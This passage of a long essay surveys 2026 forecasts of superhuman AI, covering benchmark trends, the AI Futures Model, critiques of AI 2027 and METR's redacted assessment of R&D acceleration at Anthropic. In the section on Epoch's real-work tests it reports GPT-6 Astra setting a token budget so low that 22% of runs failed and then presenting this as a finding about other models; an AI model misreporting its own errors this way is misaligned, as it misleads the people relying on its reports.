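The other two measures were the mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a definite date. For time horizons, it fitted the curves to the logarithm, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

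A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so the group tested how well each curve predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured the curve's error on models released in the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It also dropped observations to see whether that changed which curve predicted best.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in 2024. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained their models for. It also had only about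 a year of data from before the change.

The dates in the table follow from a single step up to a faster, steady pace. A pace that keeps rising would give earlier dates. Epoch AI couldn't tell which was happening, because several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. The ECI scores since then look more like a steady pace. The index rose 20 points in the roughly fourteen months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and about 17 in the next fourteen or so. The
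 second figure is based on Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, who put Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October, just behind the leaders.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such comparisons. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody has shown that a point on an AI index is the same amount of improvement at 130 as at 160, so apparent acceleration may be a property of the scale. This seems right about the ECI, and it applies equally to the steady pace I just inferred from it. The objection matters less for the time horizon, because predicting when it will reach 2,000 hours only requires the trend line to stay straight, even if the steps along it aren't equal.

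There are arguments that the trend will change again, either speeding up or slowing down. Todd reports that many people expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially, since an AI that has learned to plan and correct itself over several weeks should be able to carry on for several months. A reader replied that junior developers who can handle multi-week tasks can't necessarily lead a project of a million lines of code. As a reason to expect a slowdown, Todd suggested that Mythos might owe its strength to an unusually large increase in training compute, which a company can't repeat every few months. METR's November doubling time shows no such slowdown yet, though only a few months have passed.

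### Checkable tasks and real work

The measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking makes these fields easy to test and to train on, because reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) needs a reliable signal of success. The trend could therefore be steepest where progress is easiest to measure. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when someone judges the whole piece of work instead of only checking whether it passes automatic tests.

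In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe testing six models in October on 11 tasks done by Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. They graded the work by the standard Epoch AI applies to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the amount of text a model may produce) so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing.

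In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported a second round in November, in which again no model met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the ECI, so models with similar index scores can differ greatly in usefulness. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better human work.

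The "no task" result is less damning than it sounds, because Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test. Fable 5.1 could usually do that task acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. A test that removes tasks once AI can do them will keep showing failure until quite late. If the two rounds are comparable, the rise from 65% for Fable 5.2's predecessor to 82% for Fable 5.2 a month later also hardly suggests a fixed barrier.

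In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios amount to a little over five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half at the fast rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay grow too.

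Some of that gap may come from inferring horizons from index scores. In the spring, Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours for Mythos, twice what METR later measured. An error of that size would explain only one of the five doublings in Naam's gap, so most of it would remain.

### Choosing experiments

A Superhuman AI Researcher also needs research taste, which coding tests barely measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it, the ability to design experiments and learn from the results. The model under test describes an experiment but writes no code. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries out the experiment and reports back, and the model then decides what to try next. Each run can use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Of 24 human experts, at least two attempted each of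 the eight tasks under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard.

The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since.

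Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final results, ignoring how much computing each run used. That score has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are rapidly getting quicker at matching what a good human would have found, but their ability to surpass it, which is what matters for superintelligence, is improving much more slowly. The slower trend may partly reflect the tasks, since on most of them the data impose a theoretical limit and each further gain is presumably harder.

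None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. None of the human submissions did either, so this may reflect what anyone can do in 40 hours more than a lack of originality in AI. Judging evidence was a clearer weakness. In the strongest human runs, participants first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

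TasteVal's tasks are also clean, meaning that each experiment gets a quick and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by half or more. With so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the human experts never attempted the harder version. The older and newer models' multipliers fell by similar proportions, so messiness may lower multipliers without slowing their growth, the same pattern METR found across fields. The test could also understate what AI can do, because an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and a human run $9,123, leaving plenty of room to spend more on the AI.

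When Jaffe and Sherburn used their faster trend in the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that taste at the scale of a leading company improves as fast as it does on a single chip.

It also assumes that the rest of research taste keeps up, especially the choice of which problems to work on, and the evidence for that is much weaker. On a test that Anthropic researchers built from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, the best model picked the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to come up with better questions.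 METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Nobody yet has a doubling time for skill at choosing problems, so a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher based on time horizons and TasteVal leaves out what may be the slowest skill to improve.

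## Models of AI automating its own research

Extrapolating a trend works only while its causes stay roughly the same. People did nearly all the research behind the AI trends of the past decade, and if AI takes over that research, the pace could change a lot. Several forecasters have built models that include this feedback. These models grew out of the cruder idea that AI will match people once computers are as powerful as human brains.

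### Biological anchors and Davidson's takeoff model

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the brain and predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. That same year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. The AI Futures Project, which compiled these predictions, thinks the method has a surprisingly good track record. That is generous, because Kurzweil's and Legg's dates are still in the future, though both look much more reasonable now than they did at the time.

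A computer as fast as a brain still has to learn. In 2020 Cotra published a report on "biological anchors" that estimated how much computation the learning would take. She put the brain's work at very roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second. A person of about 30 has lived for $10^9$ seconds, so if training an AI takes as much computation as growing up does, it takes

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ operations.}$$

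Cotra's estimate was about $10^{41}$ if training instead has to repeat the work of evolution. Her other anchors fell in between. She then forecast when a developer could afford each amount, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. An algorithm that halves the computation needed for some result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and forecasters call the combination of computation and algorithmic efficiency effective compute. Her median forecast for "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, was 2050.

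The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the date depended heavily on how much weight Cotra gave each one. She has since moved towards earlier dates. By 2022 her median was about 2040, and in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she wrote that by early March her January time-horizon forecast already looked clearly too conservative.

Cotra's report assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate, regardless of who does the research. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model estimates the training requirement in the same way but has AI gradually take over the research. It splits research on software and chips into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate the first 20%. The amount of research done depends on the share of tasks automated and the computing power available for running AIs and experiments. That research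 makes software more efficient, with diminishing returns. More efficient software raises effective compute, which allows more tasks to be automated.

With Davidson's own settings, the model gave 2040 for AGI. Chips and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that newer data moves the median up to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. Davidson later studied how fast AI could improve once it does all the research. Lifland and colleagues describe a toy model of his in which superintelligence follows in about a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

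### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025, estimates the effective compute needed to fully automate coding by extending benchmark trends instead of using the comparison with the brain. If a company trains on four times as much computing power with software three times as efficient, its effective compute goes up twelvefold.

The simulation repeats one cycle. Human and AI programmers write the code for experiments, and the company's chips run them. Research taste determines how much each experiment is worth. The results make the software more efficient, though each further improvement is harder to find. Better software and more training compute then produce AIs that code better and have better research taste.

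Coding comes first. In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, until the Automated Coder (AC) arrives. But faster coding speeds up research by less than one might think. METR (2026) illustrates this with a standard formula from economics, which it says is similar to the one the AI Futures Project uses for labour and computing power. If researchers spend a share $\beta$ of their time on coding and AI multiplies their coding output by $M$ while leaving the rest of their work unchanged, total research output rises by a factor of

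$$U = M^{\beta}.$$

If half the time is spent on coding and the amount of code increases eightfold, output rises by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. Similarly, a company with eight times as many programmers and no extra chips will not make progress eight times as fast, because many of the programmers will be waiting for experiment results.

Taste matters so much once coding is automated because chips are then the scarce resource, and the way to go faster is to get more out of each experiment. Lifland estimated in August 2026 that the best researchers get about four times as much from an experiment as the median researcher. Lifland calls the speed at which AIs improve at taste "by far the most important parameter" for what happens after the AC. In April 2026, Kokotajlo set this parameter at 3.0 and Lifland set it at 2.1. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens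 the time from the AC to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

The AI Futures Project runs the simulation many times, drawing each parameter from a range, and the spread of results gives the forecast. Only some of the ranges are based on data, and the group calls the others "intuitive guesses".

### When the loop speeds up

Suppose AIs do all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. Each doubling of software efficiency makes the AIs better researchers, which multiplies the available research effort by some factor $g$. The next doubling needs $h$ times as much effort as the last, because the AIs find the easier ideas first, so it takes $h/g$ times as long. If $g$ is larger than $h$, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates without new hardware, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion.

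Davidson and Houlden tried to determine whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI would accelerate, mainly using data on how fast AI software has become more efficient. The AI Futures Project focuses on research taste. It looks at how long AI takes to double the speed-up it gives to research when only taste is improving, and defines $b$ as the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. The loop accelerates if $b$ is below 1.

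*AI 2027* used a $b$ of about 0.7. In the median case of the December 2025 model it is 1.2. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at 0.7 and 13 years at 1.2. (At 0.7 even infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months, so the model has to include a ceiling on intelligence.)

In the median case, taste alone does not cause an explosion. It does in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the explosion is at least as strong as in *AI 2027*. A strong explosion is more likely if AI arrives early. Among simulations that automated coding in 2027, 35% had a stronger feedback loop than *AI 2027*, partly because the settings that make automated coding arrive sooner also strengthen the loop that follows. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the model was right about this, since a late takeoff would start with far more chips.

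Superintelligence still arrives in many simulations without an explosion, because companies keep buying chips. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 43% chance of going from the AC to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised this to 60% because the model leaves out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

The value of $b$ depends on three estimates: how much better top researchers are than median ones, how fast ideas get harder to find, and how quickly AI taste improves. To estimate the last, the group looked at how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on various other measures, but taste may well improve at a different rate. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't trust the model "that much" on timelines, and that he trusted it even less on takeoff.

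### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that made this kind of modelling famous, came out before the model did. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over first its coding and then its research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, has AI passing human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence in early 2028. In the scenario, China steals the leading American system, the two countries cut corners on safety as they race, and AI runs most of the economy by about 2029. There are two endings, one with a race and one with a slowdown.

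Many readers took 2027 for the authors' median instead of their most likely year. Apart from Kokotajlo, the authors had medians between the late 2020s and the early 2030s, and Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one. The misreading is understandable, because Kokotajlo's record of past forecasts shows that 2027 was his median from December 2022 until January 2025, while he and his colleagues were writing most of the story. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that they had tried to pick the most likely course on the big questions and then filled in details that were each unlikely. He recalled putting a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% on the particular goals that the AIs end up with.

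The timelines model published with the scenario forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, a somewhat stronger milestone than the AC. Its simpler version extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon to the length the forecasters thought such a coder would need, then moved the date earlier to account for AI's help with research. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized the model in detail.

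The main target was the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave about 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With a starting horizon $H_0$, a first doubling time $T_0$ and a reduction $\alpha$ per doubling, the horizon after time $t$ is

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2 / \ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when $t = T_0/\alpha$, whatever the starting horizon. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, that happens after 45 months. An AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median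 moved later, to 2035.

The original model also treated the 10% as exact, even though the result was very sensitive to that figure. It fitted the past badly too. When run backwards, it implied that AI research was going over 60% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had guessed that AI tools had sped it up by between 3% and 30%. titotal found another three-parameter curve that fitted METR's 11 data points just as well, but it gave a time horizon of a few months by 2030, while the original type of curve gave infinity.

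Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty, corrected several mistakes and agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model's typical output. They kept the curve, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one day to ten, so doublings should eventually get easier. They also thought a forecast should include important factors even without good data on them, and that theirs was still the least bad model available. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, added that titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of a physics model.

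This is a fair defence of making forecasts with poor data, but a weaker defence of the curve, because when the data fit both infinity and a few months, the forecasters are choosing between them by intuition. The critique seems to have had an effect, as Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model.

Later data haven't settled the argument. Titotal's reconstruction of the curve starts at 15 minutes in April 2025 and reaches about 1.9 hours after a year, before allowing for AI's help with research. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 1.6 hours from the same start. The Mythos preview's 3.1 hours in spring 2026 is above both, but after one year the two curves are too close together to tell which shape is right.

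### Revisions up to August 2026

All medians below are for TED-AI. The April 2026 dates are approximate because the group said only that both had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down |
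| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 |

The 2025 delay in the forecast came mostly from better modelling. With every parameter at its median, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller estimated boost to research from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model ignored diminishing returns to software research, so an AI that doubled the speed of research once would have kept progress at double speed forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated the help from early AIs. Including experiment compute, which the old model left out, added about a year, and slower expected growth in chips and staff added another. Updated parameter estimates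 account for the remaining year, and only part of that came from new measurements.

The new model's forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo found that assuming a constant doubling time would delay his AC date by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if he used the faster doubling time of recent AI models.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reversed direction and moved its forecasts earlier. New models had kept to the faster trend, so it cut its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need, from three years to one. His median forecast for an AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

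Lifland thought the necessary horizon was 125 years. When a reader asked what else he and Kokotajlo disagreed on, his reply showed how much this one guess can matter. He started with Kokotajlo's median settings, which gave June 2028 for the AC. Using his own doubling time moved the date to October 2028, and using 125 years as well moved it to December 2029, close to his own result. Going from one year to 125 takes seven doublings, which would take more than two and a half years at a constant 4.5 months each. They add only 14 months because doublings in the model get progressively faster.

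A forecast shouldn't depend so much on whether an AI needs a time horizon of one year or 125 years to replace programmers, so the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update added two other ways of dating the AC. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Readers objected that a company can sell more without its AI getting much better. The other, which the forecasters gave the most weight, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

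In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that the gain over working without AI, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an AC at 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, and

$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months,}$$

which gives spring 2028. Current uplift is hard to measure, however. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04, from a METR study, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in a survey. With the same doubling time and the same target, 1.04 gives spring 2030 and 4 gives autumn 2027. That is a range of two and a half years, much better than the gap between infinity and a few months.

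Methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the AC, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but the same few people chose the parameters for every method, and the group admits that their existing beliefs could have influenced those choices without their noticing. Halstead, forecasting for the first time, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered the chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

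The August model also began to simulate training runs. Because a better algorithm improves an AI's abilities only after the company has trained a model with it, this change made very fast takeoffs less likely. Overall, the forecasts became slightly earlier and explicitly conditional on no deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, the whole group expected an SAR in 2027.

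### From automated research to superintelligence

All of this concerns AI research, but superintelligence has to be good at everything else too. The model assumes that general ability rises along with research ability, a translation the AI Futures Project itself calls "very rough". In Kokotajlo's August forecast, the step from research ability to general ability takes hardly any time. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was November 2028, a month before his median for the SAR, though the SAR should come first.

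Tadepalli's first objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) is to this step. He writes that people with long timelines usually accept that AI may automate AI research, but expect a bottleneck, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other domains, to hold up progress elsewhere. Evidence that AI is speeding up research at an AI company doesn't show whether such a bottleneck exists, so anyone who thought in October that progress would stall before it spread to other fields had no reason to change their mind in November. Tadepalli finds one plausible but says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to take a side.

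AI research benefits from the same automatic checking that makes it easy to train AI on coding. Training is harder in fields such as negotiation and hospital management, where much of what experts know was never written down, and in law and investing, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was wise. An AI can't practise a task millions of times when each attempt takes a year to score. In biology and engineering, it also has to wait for cells to grow and prototypes to break, however intelligent it is.

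Kokotajlo answers that these are research problems like any others. He accepts that current AI may lack the ability to keep learning on the job and to learn from few examples. But he thinks much larger versions of today's systems might automate nearly all AI research without either ability, and that the automated researchers would soon develop both. For example, an AI that needs a million legal cases to become a good lawyer is short of data, but it would have enough if a SAR found a way for it to learn law from as many cases as a trainee sees.

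The disagreement is therefore largely about whether research can reduce the amount of data an AI needs. For TED-AI, Kokotajlo's side seems to have the stronger argument. Human experts learn their jobs from a single career's experience, so a good enough learner can't need all that much data to reach expert skill, and AI copies could pool what they learn. Slow experiments are also less of an obstacle than they look, because TED-AI only has to match human experts, who also have to wait for, say, cells to grow. It is still unclear how long a SAR would need to find such a learning method, and it could take years.

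The argument is much weaker for superintelligence. Human careers don't prove that it's possible to be far better than the best human drug designer. If the limit is what biologists have measured so far, more experiments would be needed. AI could plan them better and robots could run more of them at once, but some would still take years.

The longest timelines come from people who also doubt the earlier steps. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, said in spring 2025 that he didn't expect AI to be able to do all remote work until around 2045. He thinks that progress in algorithms has depended on growing supplies of computing power, so many more AI researchers without more chips would soon run out of useful experiments they could run. The AI Futures Model includes this limit, but adding it delayed the coder's predicted arrival by only about a year. Epoch AI identifies another crucial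 disagreement between Lifland and Mechanize, over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AI that can do everything. If Mechanize is right, benchmark scores could rise as Lifland expects and general AI could still be decades away.

The modellers make only a small allowance for unknown obstacles. In August, Halstead set a minimum of six months between the AC and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations, to cover steps nobody had thought of. He also set a maximum of two, five or ten years in three quarters of the simulations, because AI might speed up chip production. Someone who takes the data problem seriously would want a much longer minimum, and could accept the rest of the model while expecting superintelligence well into the 2030s.

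## Measurements inside AI companies

Every model of automated research needs an estimate of how much AI speeds up research today, and until late 2026 outsiders mostly had to guess. That autumn, three leading companies published their own figures, and Anthropic also let METR study its internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates.

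### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR didn't ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

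Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models, dating each by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the last year brought about as much progress as two years at the earlier pace.

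That interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. The best public scores on Epoch AI's own index have risen at a fairly steady pace since mid-2024, so the doubling is specific to one company and depends partly on models that the public has never used. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts those internal models in favour of the estimate. It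 argues that they make it harder to believe that Anthropic had a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, which one could argue from the public models alone.

### How much of it is due to AI

Of the possible reasons for a company's speedup, METR is confident in ruling out only faster growth in training compute. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

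This AI also worked mostly as an assistant to people. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also saw no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for forecasting 2027, but the analysis behind it is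 also missing.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the details could help other developers go faster. This is believable, since a company that wanted to exaggerate its progress would be unlikely to hide the best evidence for it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have guessed 50%.

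Other facts also bear on how far to rely on METR's judgement. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also pointed out that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

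Anthropic's published statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold in its safety policy. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just under two, and it added that it might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated that one of the report's main indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted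 evidence, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

### From twice the progress to ten times the work

Cotra calculated how much AI must have sped up researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. The speedup must be much more than twofold, because progress also depends on things other than their work.

Researchers improve only the software part of effective compute, not the training compute. Let $s$ be the share of normal progress that comes from software, and let training compute keep growing at its usual rate. To make overall progress $a$ times as fast, software has to improve $x$ times as fast, where

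$$a = s\,x + (1 - s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = 1 + \frac{a - 1}{s}.$$

If software accounts for between half and two-thirds of progress, doubling the total takes software that improves 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in the sense that research output is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute also stays on its old trend, AI has to multiply labour by

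$$u = x^2.$$

Forecasters call $u$ the labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' own work. It can be calculated for METR's whole range of estimates.

| Overall speed-up | Software must improve faster by | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low case) | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 (index with all developers) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
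| 3 (METR's high case) | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

Squaring widens the uncertainty, so METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes about 2 to 25 for labour. Cotra allows for some of this uncertainty, and for the part of the speed-up that AI did not cause, by using 2 to 3 for software, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

Cotra's last step raises her estimate of the uplift from AI again. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power made up for good ideas getting harder to find. At twice the pace, a company uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, but its human workforce grows no faster than before, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold that pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the uplift at perhaps 10, with a lot of uncertainty. She describes this as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth far more than giving each of them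 nine colleagues.

If the uplift continues to grow with the models' abilities, progress compounds, and an extrapolation that Cotra herself calls naive gives superintelligence within a year. The step that raises today's uplift to 10 also gives reason to doubt this extrapolation, because it implies that much of each new gain in labour is needed just to maintain the current pace of progress. Progress will keep accelerating only if the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and METR's evidence on that is largely hidden.

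### The AI Futures Project's revision

In the AI Futures Project's response on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's figures implied an overall speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$). That would put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

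They then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several ways, most of them deliberately simple.

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
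| Davidson's toy model, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research-taste line gives July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for parameter uncertainty. The index method gives December if staff have reported their uplift accurately, and July if AI was doing no meaningful automation a year ago.

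For the filtered model, unlike the others, the forecasters ran their usual simulation and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. In those histories, the median arrival of the SAR was three months later. Typically, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and further automation then sped up progress. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gives later dates, because it implies slower growth between May and November than in most of the histories kept using the November condition alone.

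The February 2027 date doesn't deserve much weight. At most about one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulated histories reached a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so the ones that pass his filter have the most extreme settings. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, the filter selects the settings that best hide the error. The group looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

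The simple methods mostly agree on the second half of 2027, but they aren't independent. METR's estimate, the staff reports and the automation figures all come from Anthropic, so a mistake about the company would shift nearly every row of the table in the same direction.

Weighing this evidence, every forecaster in the group now expects the SAR in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo had given the SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

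### Whether more experiments explain the speed-up

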